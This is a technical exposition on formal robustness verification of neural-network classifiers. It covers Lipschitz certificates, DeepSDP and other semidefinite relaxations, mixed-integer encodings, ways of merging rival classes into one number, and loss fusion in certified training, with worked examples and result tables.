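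They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with operations that only shift values horizontally or vertically. They prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

Leino shows that the check can certify too small a radius for ReLU networks even when every constant is exact. Points with the same margin form a surface made of flat pieces, but points at a fixed distance from a corner of the decision boundary form a curved surface. For example, suppose the margin equals the largest of 100 input coordinates, so the decision changes only where all of them are negative. The Lipschitz constant is 1. If every coordinate is 0.9, the check certifies a radius of 0.9, but the nearest boundary point, the origin, is 9 away.

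The loss can affect nearly all points near a corner. Among points with ten coordinates, each between 0 and 1, the same check certifies none at radius 1, although 99.75% are robust at that radius.

The problem is how ReLU networks represent the decision boundary. Leino proves that every decision boundary of a Lipschitz function is also the boundary of a Lipschitz function for which the check is exact. He suggests using smooth activation functions to get closer to such a function.

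### Describing a network with quadratic constraints

An ellipsoid can be long in one direction and thin in the others. For the logits (2 + t, 1 + t, 0), a thin ellipsoid stretched along (1, 1, 0) certifies the decision, but the ball does not. DeepSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues, can find such an ellipsoid by replacing the network with quadratic constraints.

If a ReLU unit has input z and output a, three constraints describe it exactly:

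a(z − a) = 0, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z

For an input coordinate x between l and u, the constraint is (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. DeepSDP can also link two units with another quadratic constraint. When one unit's input exceeds the other's, its output exceeds the other's by an amount between zero and the difference between their inputs.

The S-procedure, a technique from control theory, uses these constraints to prove that some quantity is never positive. The verifier multiplies each constraint by a weight, called a multiplier, and adds the results to the quantity. Multipliers for inequalities can't be negative. If the total is at most zero for all values of the variables, including values the network can't produce, then the quantity is at most zero whenever the network actually runs, because the added terms are never negative there.

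For example, let a = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1. To prove that a is at most 1, give the input constraint a multiplier of ½ and the first ReLU constraint a multiplier of 1:

(a − 1) + ½(1 − x²) + a(x − a) = −½(x − a)² − ½(a − 1)²

The right side is never positive. In a real run, ½(1 − x²) is at least zero and a(x − a) is zero, so a − 1 is at most zero.

For a larger network, the total has the form vᵀMv, where v lists all the inputs and hidden outputs, followed by a 1. The total is at most zero for every v exactly when the matrix M has no positive eigenvalue. This condition is a linear matrix inequality because the entries of M depend linearly on the multipliers, so a semidefinite program can search for multipliers that satisfy it.

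To certify an input against rival class j, the verifier applies the procedure to y_j − y_c. In this per-class form of DeepSDP, Fazlyab and colleagues solve one matrix inequality, with its own multipliers, for each half-space of the correct-class region.

The relaxation can also give a single enclosure, an ellipsoid defined by a matrix A and a vector b. The quantity is then |Ay + b|² − 1, which is at most zero inside the ellipsoid. The solver optimizes A, b and the multipliers together to find the smallest-volume ellipsoid that the relaxation can prove contains every output.

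### The size of the problem and the quality of the bounds

For a box-shaped input set, DeepSDP needs one multiplier per input coordinate, three per ReLU unit, and one per linked pair of units. The network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units therefore has 784 + 600 = 1,384 multipliers without links and 21,284 with all 19,900 links. The matrix M has 985 rows and columns. Bounding the outputs in one direction adds one variable, while an ellipsoid for ten logits adds 65.

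In experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues, links between layers tightened the bounds considerably, but links within a layer made no difference.

They also compared upper bounds on the output of small random networks with ten inputs and one output, averaging over 100 networks for each depth. The exact values come from mixed-integer programming. The "lifted SDP" is an earlier semidefinite relaxation that represents each product of variables by a new variable.

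| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Lifted SDP | Linear program | DeepSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34.2 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79.0 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 | 164.6 s |

These 2019 results come from a personal computer with 8 GB of memory. DeepSDP's bound was about 5% too high with one hidden layer and 24% too high with two. There are no exact values for deeper networks, so the table doesn't show how much of the bound's growth reflects growth in the true value. Fazlyab and colleagues considered limited scalability a general drawback of semidefinite programs.

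Azuma and Yamashita (2025) studied when DeepSDP's bounds are exact. The bounds are exact for a single ReLU unit, as in the proof above, and for a single layer with a box-shaped input set and a diagonal weight matrix. In that layer, each unit depends on a different input, so the problem splits into single-unit problems.

They also give a result for ball-shaped input sets, but it can't hold for every weight matrix. One counterexample has six ReLU units without biases, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 60° apart. On the unit disc, their outputs add up to at most 2. If x is chosen at random on the unit circle and each output is replaced with a = 0.354 + ½z, where z is the unit's input, these values satisfy all of DeepSDP's constraints on average. A DeepSDP proof has to hold for all values of the variables, so it also holds on average for these. The bound therefore can't be lower than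 their average total, 6 × 0.354 = 2.12, which is above 2.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that its own semidefinite relaxation, a related method, is exact in a narrower case, where the input ball is centred at zero and each coordinate goes straight into a ReLU. Ordinary linear-bound methods first enclose the ball in a box, which can loosen the bound by a factor of up to √n for n coordinates. For example, the minimum of −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) is −√2 on the unit disc but −2 on the surrounding box.

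### An ellipsoid certificate implies one for every rival

Suppose DeepSDP proves that an ellipsoid contains all the outputs, and that this ellipsoid lies inside the correct-class region. The same multipliers, after rescaling, then prove robustness against each rival class separately.

Let u = Ay + b, so that the ellipsoid is the set where |u| ≤ 1. For a rival class j, y_j − y_c = −μ + g·u, where μ is the margin at the ellipsoid's centre and g is a fixed vector. The largest value of this difference on the ellipsoid is −μ + |g|. The ellipsoid lies inside the correct-class region, so |g| ≤ μ.

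For every u, inside the ellipsoid or not, g·u ≤ |g||u| ≤ ½|g|(|u|² + 1). Subtracting μ, which is at least |g|, gives

y_j − y_c ≤ ½|g|(|u|² − 1)

In the ellipsoid certificate, |u|² − 1 plus the weighted constraints is at most zero for all values of the variables. Multiplying by ½|g| and applying the inequality above shows that y_j − y_c plus the rescaled constraints is also at most zero. Since ½|g| is positive, the multipliers for the inequality constraints stay nonnegative, so this is a valid DeepSDP certificate for rival j. Repeating the argument for each rival completes the proof.

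The converse can fail because the K − 1 separate proofs may need different multipliers. For example, a network might have logits (0, −a₁, −a₂), where a₁ = max(0, x₁) and a₂ = max(0, x₂). The original input is (1, 1), and x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 3. The logit for class 1 is never smaller than the other two. The constraint a₁ ≥ 0 proves this for class 2, and a₂ ≥ 0 proves it for class 3.

No single ellipsoid can prove that the correct class's logit is at least as large as those of both class 2 and class 3. The network can produce the logits (0, 0, 0), which lie on the boundary planes for both classes. An ellipsoid that contained this point and stayed inside the correct-class region would have to be tangent to both planes there. This is impossible because an ellipsoid is smooth and so has only one tangent plane at each point.

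The problem also occurs without ties. If the logits are changed to (1, −a₁, −a₂) and each input ranges from −1 to 9, both margins lie between 1 and 10, and the same two constraints certify the input. An ellipsoid that bounded the outputs and certified the input would give an ellipse in the (u, v) plane, where u and v are the margins over classes 2 and 3. That ellipse would have to contain (1, 1), (1, 10) and (10, 1) without reaching negative margins, and no such ellipse exists. The limiting curve is the parabola (u − v)² = 8(u + v) − 16, which touches both axes and passes through (1, 1), (1, 9) and (9, 1), so an ellipse works only if the largest margin is below 9.

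### The tightest set may be the wrong one

When one enclosure of the outputs fails to certify safety, a looser one of the same shape may succeed. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) show this in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* with a network that applies a ReLU to each of two inputs. The inputs satisfy |x₁ − 1| + |x₂| ≤ 1, so the outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An output is safe if y₂ is at least −0.5, and every output meets this condition because a ReLU never returns a negative number.

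The smallest disc around the triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. It reaches down to y₂ = −1, so it can't prove safety. The Lipschitz method gives the same disc, since ReLUs have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Moving the centre up to (1, 0.75) requires a radius of 1.25 to contain the triangle. The new disc has 56% more area, but it proves safety because its lowest point is at y₂ = −0.5. Moving the centre further up flattens the lower edge and brings it closer to the true minimum, y₂ = 0. In the limit, the disc becomes a half-plane, which is the best enclosure for checking a single half-space.

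The smallest ellipse around the triangle reaches down to y₂ = −⅓. It proves safety for the limit of −0.5 but would not for a limit of −0.25. Choosing an ellipsoid by volume alone, as DeepSDP does for its enclosure, can therefore miss a proof that a larger ellipsoid would provide.

Anderson and Sojoudi consider random input noise, not the worst case. Their method samples inputs, runs the network and fits a set around the sampled outputs. The fit maximises the smallest safety margin in the set minus a penalty for the set's size. With 291 samples, the fitted disc contains at least 90% of the random outputs, with 99.999% confidence. An attacker could still choose an input whose output falls outside the disc, so the disc doesn't certify local robustness. The larger disc calculated above contains every output, so the geometric point also holds in the worst case.

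A size penalty can leave the guarantee almost as strong. In a second experiment, Anderson and Sojoudi used a network with five inputs and two outputs, and ellipses aligned with the spread of the sampled outputs. Without a penalty, the ellipse was far larger than the output set and guaranteed a safety margin of 42.72. With a strong penalty, it fit the outputs closely and the guaranteed margin fell only to 42.48. They warn that the loss can be much greater when the shape isn't aligned with the outputs, and that the penalty can then prevent a proof that would otherwise succeed.

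## Can all rival classes be merged into one number?

A verifier can replace the K − 1 separate conditions with one number, which can be the largest lead of any rival class, the sum of all positive leads, or a smooth sum of exponentials. The first two give the right answer if computed exactly, but bounding them adds errors that separate checks avoid. The third makes the verifier reject some robust inputs even when it is computed exactly, though it once made training much faster on datasets with many classes.

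The lead of a rival j is y_j − y_c, which is the margin with its sign reversed. An input is robust if no rival's lead is ever positive.

### The largest lead

A ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)

A verifier can therefore add layers to the network that compare the leads in pairs, then compare the winners, until one number remains. With ten classes there are nine leads, so this takes eight ReLUs in four rounds. With 1,000 classes it takes 998 ReLUs in ten rounds. The number b must also pass through each ReLU layer unchanged. Adding a large constant beforehand keeps that unit always on, and subtracting it afterwards restores b, so this step adds no error.

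The extended network has a single output, and the input is robust exactly when this output is never positive. But the added ReLUs can be unstable, and the verifier then has to relax them.

The one-input network used earlier to compare slopes shows the effect. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and a₁ = max(0, x). Class 2 has a lead of −2a₁ − 0.8 and class 3 has a lead of 2x − 2a₁ − 0.8. The difference between them is 2x, so the largest lead is

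−2a₁ − 0.8 + max(0, 2x)

This equals −0.8 for every x, because max(0, 2x) is the same as 2a₁. To bound it from above, the verifier replaces the added ReLU with its upper line, x + 1. The expression becomes x + 0.2 − 2a₁, which is 0.2 at x = 0, so the test fails. A better lower line for a₁ can't help, because a₁ itself is zero at x = 0. Separate checks certify this input, as shown earlier.

The error is greatest where two rivals tie. If the difference between their leads ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is too high by −lu/(u − l) at a tie. Here the range is [−2, 2], so the error is 1, the full distance from −0.8 to 0.2. If one rival always scores higher than the other, the added unit is stable and there is no error.

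Branch and bound can remove the error. Splitting the added unit divides the inputs at x = 0, which also makes a₁ stable in each half. The largest lead is then exactly −0.8 in both halves. Unlike the separate checks, the merged test needs this split to certify the input.

### Letting a solver pick the rival

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) covers all the rival classes with one mixed-integer program. The program searches for an allowed input at which the highest rival logit exceeds the correct class's logit. If no such input exists, the network is robust.

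The program gives each rival i a switch s_i that is either 0 or 1, and requires exactly one switch to be 1. Let t be the highest rival logit, l_i the lower limit of y_i, and U_i the highest upper limit among the other rivals. The constraints for each rival are

t ≥ y_i
t ≤ y_i + (1 − s_i)(U_i − l_i)

If s_i = 1, the two constraints force t to equal y_i. If s_i = 0, the second constraint is too weak to restrict t. The solver can therefore set s_i = 1 only for a rival with the highest logit. A semidefinite program can use similar selector variables.

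This encoding is exact as long as the switches are whole numbers. Solvers usually begin by allowing fractions, which makes the problem a linear program but loosens the encoding. Suppose two rival logits each range from 0 to 4, and both are currently 0. With both switches at ½, the constraints allow t to be as high as 2, although the true maximum is 0. For two rivals, the ReLU version has the same error if the verifier computes the range of their difference from the two separate logit ranges, and a smaller error if it bounds the difference directly.

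The limits in such constraints have a large effect on running time. Tjeng and colleagues also encode each unstable hidden ReLU with a switch, using separate lower and upper limits for its input. On one MNIST network, replacing these two limits with a single symmetric one raised the mean time per image from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

Good limits also let the solver drop rivals in advance. If a rival's highest possible logit is no greater than another rival's lowest, it can be left out of the maximum. Tjeng and colleagues measured how many classes they could rule out on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

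| Network and training | Classes ruled out | Unstable units | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, linear-programming bounds | 6.57 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 3.14 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional, linear-programming bounds | 6.87 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| Two hidden layers of 200, adversarial | 4.77 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer of 500, semidefinite bounds | 0.00 | 298 | 312.4 s |

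The first two networks have the same architecture but differ in the numbers of both classes ruled out and unstable units, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more. The third and fifth have similar numbers of unstable units, and the one with no classes ruled out took nearly seven times as long. This suggests that the number of remaining rival classes matters, although these two networks also differ in size and training.

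For the first network, the solver reached a definite answer for every test image, which gave an exact robust accuracy of 95.62%. Earlier methods had only bounded it between 94.18% and 95.89%. On the last network, the solver hit its 20-minute limit on many images. An earlier semidefinite verifier had certified 372 of these, so an exact formulation with a time limit can miss robust inputs that a relaxation certifies.

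### Adding up the positive leads

Instead of finding the largest lead, a verifier can add up all the positive ones:

s = the sum of max(0, y_j − y_c) over all rivals j

No term is negative, so s is zero if no rival is ahead and positive if at least one is. Computing s takes one added layer with K − 1 ReLUs.

The sum is exact, but its relaxation is very weak: without splitting, it can't certify any input that the ranges of the leads don't already certify. Suppose the verifier's bounds allow a rival's lead to range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The upper line over this rival's ReLU is zero at l and positive everywhere above it, so the bound on s is positive unless the lead stays at its lower limit for every allowed input. If no range extends above zero, all the added units are off and s is zero, but then the ranges already prove robustness.

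In the one-input network with slope ½, both leads have an upper bound of 0.2. The bound on s is 0.27, though s is zero everywhere. If the verifier chooses slopes separately when computing each added unit's range, both ranges end at −0.8 and the test passes.

So merging the rivals in this way doesn't remove the K-fold computation of backward bounds. The verifier still has to bound every lead tightly, now to find the ranges of the added hidden units. It avoids this work only if it finds the ranges with a quicker method, such as intervals, and then it certifies fewer inputs.

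The sum also works poorly as an objective for attacks such as PGD. Where no rival is ahead, every ReLU in the sum is off and the gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, whereas the largest lead still provides one.

### Compiling other conditions into layers

The practical advantage of added layers is that they work with existing verifiers. Many verifiers handle only simple lists of conditions on the outputs, and their code can be difficult or impossible to change. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) compiles more complicated conditions into extra layers, so the verifier only has to check one output against a threshold.

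The sum of ReLUs is enough when a counterexample needs to satisfy only one condition from a list. Nested conditions are harder, because a list joined by "and" is true when its sum is zero, while a list joined by "or" is true when its sum is positive. Afzal and colleagues combine the two kinds of list by subtracting one layer's result from a small constant.

For example, suppose a counterexample must satisfy both p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0. For a small positive η, the added layer computes

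v = max(0, p + η/2) + max(0, q + η/2)

If both conditions hold, v is at most η, so the next layer's output, max(0, 2η − v), is at least η. Adding several such terms covers a list of alternatives, since the total is at least η whenever any alternative holds. If the verifier proves that the total is always below η, there is no counterexample.

A proof for the extended network is therefore valid for the original one. A counterexample for the extended network may narrowly fail to be one for the original, because p can be slightly positive while v is still below η. For the kinds of conditions they tested, Afzal and colleagues prove that a reported counterexample misses violating the original condition by at most 2η. They set η to 0.0001 and saw no false counterexamples. The number of added units grows in proportion to the length of the condition.

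One application is top-k robustness, which requires the set of k highest-scoring classes to stay the same. It fails if any class outside the original set overtakes any class inside it, so with ten classes and k = 2 there are 8 × 2 = 16 comparisons. A looser version accepts an altered input if either the top class or the top-two set is unchanged. A counterexample must then violate both requirements, so this version needs the nested construction.

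Other conditions concern confidence, the probability that softmax assigns to a class. A user might want to ignore a wrong answer unless the network gives it at least 80% confidence. Softmax contains exponentials, so Afzal and colleagues replace this condition with a comparison of logits. If the winning class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by less than ln 4, or about 1.39, its confidence must be below 80%. The verifier therefore looks only for wrong answers that win by at least that much.

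This is safe but not exact. With ten classes, the top class's logit can be 1.39 above the next highest with a confidence of only 31%, if the other nine logits are equal. The verifier can therefore report a counterexample that the user wanted to ignore.

Afzal and colleagues ran 8,870 benchmarks, each a network paired with a condition. The networks ranged from one with 512 ReLUs to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Only on MNIST did they compare conditions compiled into added layers with direct encodings, using Marabou, a verifier that accepts complicated conditions. Marabou timed out less often with the added layers. The competition winner α,β-CROWN, which has no interface for expressing such conditions directly, did better still with the layers.

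The CIFAR-10 results show what the nested conditions can cost. The figures are percentages of the benchmarks:

| Condition | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top class | 72.1 | 14.4 | 13.4 |
| Same top-two set | 45.2 | 13.5 | 41.3 |
| Same top class or same top-two set | 51.5 | 9.2 | 39.3 |

The last condition is weaker than the first, so every input that is robust in the ordinary sense meets it. Yet the share of benchmarks for which the verifier proved it was 21 percentage points lower. The networks and images were the same, so the drop came from the harder encoding. On the smaller MNIST networks, the share proved rose from 70% to 82%, as expected for a weaker condition.

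The results on the largest network are weak evidence that the method scales. At each confidence threshold, there were only 18 benchmarks, and 11 of them timed out. These benchmarks also involved one fixed target class, so they didn't test how well the method merges 999 rivals.

For a set of traffic-sign classifiers, the verifier found counterexamples in 42 of 45 cases whether the confidence threshold was zero or 98%, so ignoring low-confidence errors did not reduce the number. One network's classification changed from an 80 km/h limit to a 120 km/h limit with 99.99% confidence.

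### A smooth sum of exponentials

The third way to merge the rivals replaces the largest lead with a smooth function of all of them:

L = log( the sum of exp(y_j − y_c) over all rivals j )

Let m be the largest lead. One term of the sum equals exp(m), and none of the K − 1 terms is larger, so the sum lies between exp(m) and (K − 1)·exp(m). Taking logarithms gives

m ≤ L ≤ m + log(K − 1)

If L is never positive, neither is m, so the input is robust. But L can be positive when m is negative. The gap between L and m is largest when all the rivals tie, where it equals log(K − 1). This maximum is 2.20 for 10 classes, 5.29 for 200 and 6.91 for 1,000.

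For example, suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 2 and every rival a logit of 0, for all allowed inputs. The input is robust because the correct class always has the highest logit. But L = −2 + 2.20 = 0.20, so the smooth test fails to certify it. With 1,000 classes, the test would fail even if the correct class's logit were 6 higher than every rival's.

Softmax gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(L)), so L ≤ 0 means this probability is at least one half. In the ten-class example it is 45%, and the condition fails even though each rival has only about 6%. A class that beats the runner-up by 1.39 can have a confidence anywhere from 31% to 80%, because it also depends on the other rivals' scores.

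Multiplying all the leads by a factor before taking exponentials, and dividing L by the same factor afterwards, shrinks the gap. In the ten-class example, a factor of 2 lowers the result from 0.20 to −0.90, which certifies the input. But the exponentials also become steeper, so straight lines fit them less well.

The one-input network has only two rivals, so its smooth gap is small. The table compares the largest values of the three merged quantities with the bounds a verifier computes with slope ½ for a₁. Each test passes only if its value is zero or less.

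| Merged quantity | Exact maximum | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest lead | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sum of positive leads | 0 | 0.27 |
| Smooth sum, L | −0.11 | 0.51 |

All three would certify the input if computed exactly, and none does after relaxation.

### Loss fusion

The smooth sum L was used mainly in training. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise, equals log(1 + exp(L)). Certified training needs an upper bound on this loss over all allowed inputs. Earlier methods bounded each margin with a backward pass and put the K results into the loss formula.

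In 2020, Xu and colleagues introduced loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's only output. Each rival class contributes an exponential to the loss. Because an exponential curves upwards, a straight line between the ends of its range is an upper bound, and the slope of that line gives the rival its weight. The method adds the weighted rows for all the rivals into a single row and carries it back through the network, which reduces the backward computation from K rows to one.

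The fused bound can also be tighter. Suppose two rivals have leads of x and −x, with x between −1 and 1. Bounding the leads separately gives a maximum of 1 for each, so the bound on the quantity inside the logarithm is 1 + e + e ≈ 6.44. But the two leads can't both be 1, and the true maximum is 1 + e + 1/e ≈ 4.09. With fusion, the lines that bound the two exponentials from above have opposite slopes, so the x terms cancel and the bound equals the true maximum.

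Xu and colleagues prove that fusion never gives a worse bound if both methods start from the same ranges for the margins. This guarantee doesn't cover the fused method as they ran it, because it gets these ranges from intervals, while the older method bounds the margins with the tighter backward pass.

On CIFAR-10, fusion reduced ResNeXt's slowdown from ninefold to 3.8-fold and its memory use from 43.7 to 18.6 gigabytes. On TinyImageNet, memory limits allowed a seven-layer network without fusion to process only 12 images at a time, and one pass through the data took 4,344 seconds. With fusion, it processed 600 at a time and a pass took 98 seconds.

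Merging the rival classes into one number made it possible to train with linear bounds on TinyImageNet and on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels. The ImageNet network classified 16.23% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 8.73%, compared with 6.13% for an earlier network trained with intervals alone.

Xu and colleagues certified all their test images with intervals, not the fused bound, and they also finished training with intervals. The ImageNet run had 100 passes of ordinary training, then 80 in which ε grew and the weight on the fused bound fell to zero, then 60 with intervals alone. Fusion helped train the network during the middle stage, but the certification didn't depend on the smooth test or its log(K − 1) gap.

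Newer methods no longer need it. They combine the loss on adversarial examples with a loss based on interval bounds, which take little computation however many classes there are. One of them, CC-IBP, computes each margin at an adversarial input and an interval lower bound on the same margin, then puts a weighted average of the two into the cross-entropy loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a term that pulls the network's last hidden layer towards that of an adversarially trained teacher, and calls the result CC-Dist. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with ordinary accuracy in brackets:

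| Dataset and ε | Loss fusion | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 33.4 (46.3) | 34.9 (54.1) | 35.1 (55.2) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 15.9 (27.8) | 26.5 (41.3) | 27.6 (43.9) |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64, 1/255 | 8.7 (16.2) | 13.6 (26.4) | 14.1 (28.6) |

Part of the improvement in certified accuracy comes from the verifier. De Palma used branch and bound with up to ten minutes per image, while the loss-fusion networks were verified with only a single interval pass. Tuning matters too. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* systematically tuned several methods and found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii.

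## Can one semidefinite program cover every rival class?

One semidefinite program (SDP) can cover every rival class if the solver chooses the rival together with the perturbed input. If solved exactly, this merged problem gives the same answer as K − 1 separate ones. After relaxation, its bound is never better than the lowest bound from separate programs with the same constraints, and it can be worse. Merging can still help, because solving one program instead of K − 1 leaves time to add more constraints.

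### A semidefinite program for one rival

DeepSDP, described earlier, represents a ReLU with input x and output a by three conditions: a(x − a) = 0, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, had already used these conditions to bound the margin over one rival. For a single ReLU, their method works as follows:

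1. List the variables after a 1, giving (1, x, a).
2. Make a matrix with one entry for each product of two items in the list, such as xa or a².
3. Rewrite each constraint in terms of these entries. The condition a(x − a) = 0 says that the entry for a² equals the entry for xa. The range l ≤ x ≤ u becomes x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.
4. Stop requiring the entries to be true products, and require only that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

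Every constraint is now linear in the matrix entries, so the problem is convex. Any matrix that meets the condition in step 4 and has a 1 in its top-left corner contains the average products for some random choice of x and a. The relaxed program therefore requires the ReLU's equations to hold only on average.

The SDP limits the average of a to at most half the average of x plus half the root mean square of x. If x ranges from −1 to 1, this gives an upper bound of ½x + ½, the same line that linear methods use. If x ranges from −4 to 1, the SDP allows a = 1 at x = 0, while the linear bound allows only 0.8. The SDP can therefore be looser than a linear program for a single ReLU.

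With several ReLUs, the SDP has an advantage because one matrix contains all their products. Suppose two units have inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. The true maximum of the sum of their outputs is 2. A linear program gives 3, because it bounds each unit as if its input could reach 2 regardless of the other. The SDP gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41, because the mean squares of the two inputs add up to at most 4 in the SDP, so they can't both be large.

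The gap between the linear and SDP bounds grows with the size of the network. For one hidden layer of m units with random weights of 1 or −1 and d inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2. With high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the ratio of the linear bound to the SDP bound therefore grows at least in proportion to √d.

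They tested three MNIST networks on 1,000 images at ε = 0.1. The figures are percentages of all the images:

| Network's training | Withstood PGD | Certified by SDP | Certified by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier semidefinite bound | 85 | 80 | 3 |
| Linear-programming bound | 82 | 80 | 78 |
| Adversarial examples | 91 | 82 | 0 |

The linear program worked only on the network trained for it. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. Both relaxations used interval bounds on the hidden units of the third network, so tighter bounds might have helped either one.

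### Smaller matrices and extra inequalities

For a whole network, the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, plus one extra row. A network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 100 units therefore needs 1,585 rows. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) replaced this matrix with one block for each pair of neighbouring layers. For the network above, the first block has 885 rows and the other seven have 201 each.

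The split doesn't weaken the bound. No constraint uses a product of units from distant layers, so the program can omit the matrix entries for those products. If neighbouring blocks agree on the layer they share, a standard theorem guarantees that the missing entries can be filled in without giving the large matrix a negative eigenvalue.

Batten and colleagues also added the upper line of each ReLU, which makes the SDP at least as tight as the linear program and lets the verifier delete units that are always off. Without the line, the SDP is loose even for these units. For example, if x ranges from −4 to 0, it allows an output of ½ at x = −1, although the real output is always 0.

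Multiplying inequalities gives a further improvement. If a ≥ 0 and u − x ≥ 0, then their product ua − xa is also at least zero. The matrix already has an entry for xa, so this is a new linear constraint. Researchers call such constraints RLT cuts, after the reformulation-linearisation technique.

*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that one family of these cuts adds computing time without tightening the bound. Multiplying a − x ≥ 0 by itself gives (a − x)² ≥ 0, which the condition on the eigenvalues already guarantees because the average of a square is never negative.

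In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022), Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio worked out which cuts help. Their main method uses three cuts for each pair of units in neighbouring layers, or 30,000 for two layers of 100 units. They add the cuts in stages, starting with the pairs joined by the largest weights, and stop once the bound certifies the input. In tests on small random networks, the first 20% of the cuts gave most of the improvement.

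The table shows results for the first 100 MNIST test images. The name 9×100 means eight hidden layers of 100 units and an output layer. The radius is 0.026 for the narrower networks and 0.015 for the wider ones.

| Network | Withstood PGD | Linear program | Layered SDP | Layered SDP with up to 20% of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 91 | 21 | 75 | 90 |
| 9×100 | 86 | 18 | 35 | 70 |
| 6×200 | 96 | 30 | 92 | – |
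| 9×200 | 91 | 27 | 42 | – |

The cuts doubled the number of certified images for the 9×100 network. They also raised the average time per image from 7,119 to 10,800 seconds in Lan and colleagues' timing runs. This time covers up to nine rival classes, so a verifier that handled all the rivals together might be able to use more cuts in the same time.

### Letting the solver choose the rival

Boyer and colleagues give each rival class j a switch s_j, which is 0 or 1, and require the switches to add up to 1. The merged program minimises

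y_c − (the sum of s_j·y_j over all rivals j)

over the perturbed inputs and the switches. If s_j = 1, this expression is the margin over class j. The merged problem therefore has the same possible values as the K − 1 per-class problems put together, and its minimum is the smallest of their minima. Boyer and colleagues state this as a theorem.

The mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues also used switches, but it needed constraints to tie them to the highest rival logit. Here, minimizing the objective selects that logit without those constraints. If the logits were exact, allowing fractional switches would not lower the minimum, since a weighted average of the rivals' logits can't exceed the highest one.

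The difficulty is that the objective multiplies switches by hidden units. Boyer and colleagues add the switches to the last matrix block, so that each product s_j·a has its own entry. If a lies between 0 and U, four inequalities limit the product:

s_j·a ≥ 0
s_j·a ≤ U·s_j
s_j·a ≤ a
s_j·a ≥ a − U(1 − s_j)

These limits force the product to be correct when s_j is 0 or 1, but allow a range of values when s_j is a fraction. The program contains similar limits on the products of switches and logits. It also requires s_i·s_j = 0 for any two different rivals, because only one switch can be on.

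Two more families of inequalities link pairs of rivals. If L and U are the lower and upper limits of the logits, they simplify to

s_j·y_j ≤ s_j·U_j + (1 − s_i − s_j)(y_i − L_i)
s_j·y_j ≥ y_i − (1 − s_j)U_i

The upper inequality follows from the other constraints, so it can't tighten the bound. The lower one requires the selected rival to score at least as high as every other rival. It can exclude some choices of the switches, but never the best choice for an attacker.

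### Why merging cannot tighten the bound

Suppose the verifier solves all K − 1 per-class programs with the same network constraints as the merged program, including the logit limits. Let j be the rival with the lowest bound. We can extend the solution for j to the merged program by setting s_j = 1 and the other switches to 0, and filling in the products accordingly. This extended solution satisfies the merged program's constraints and has the same objective value.

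Only the constraint y_j ≥ y_i, for every other rival i, needs checking. If some y_i were higher than y_j, the same matrix would give a smaller margin over i than over j. The per-class bound for i would then be lower than the bound for j, which contradicts the choice of j. The merged minimum is therefore at most the lowest per-class bound.

It can be strictly lower, as the one-input network used earlier shows. The network's input x ranges from −1 to 1, and its unstable unit is a₁ = max(0, x). The two margins are 2a₁ + 0.8 and 2(a₁ − x) + 0.8, and each has a true minimum of 0.8. The per-class SDPs find these minima exactly because they require a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ x.

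The merged objective is 2a₁ + 0.8 − 2s₃x. Consider an average over two equally likely cases:

| Case | x | Selected rival | a₁ in the relaxation | True a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | Class 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | Class 3 | 0 | 1 |

Case B breaks the ReLU's rule, but a₁ ≥ x still holds on average because a₁ and x both average 0. The average of s₃x is ½, and the objective is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. All the inequalities listed above also hold, so the merged SDP can't certify this input, although both separate SDPs can. The previous section's ReLU encoding of the largest lead failed by the same amount.

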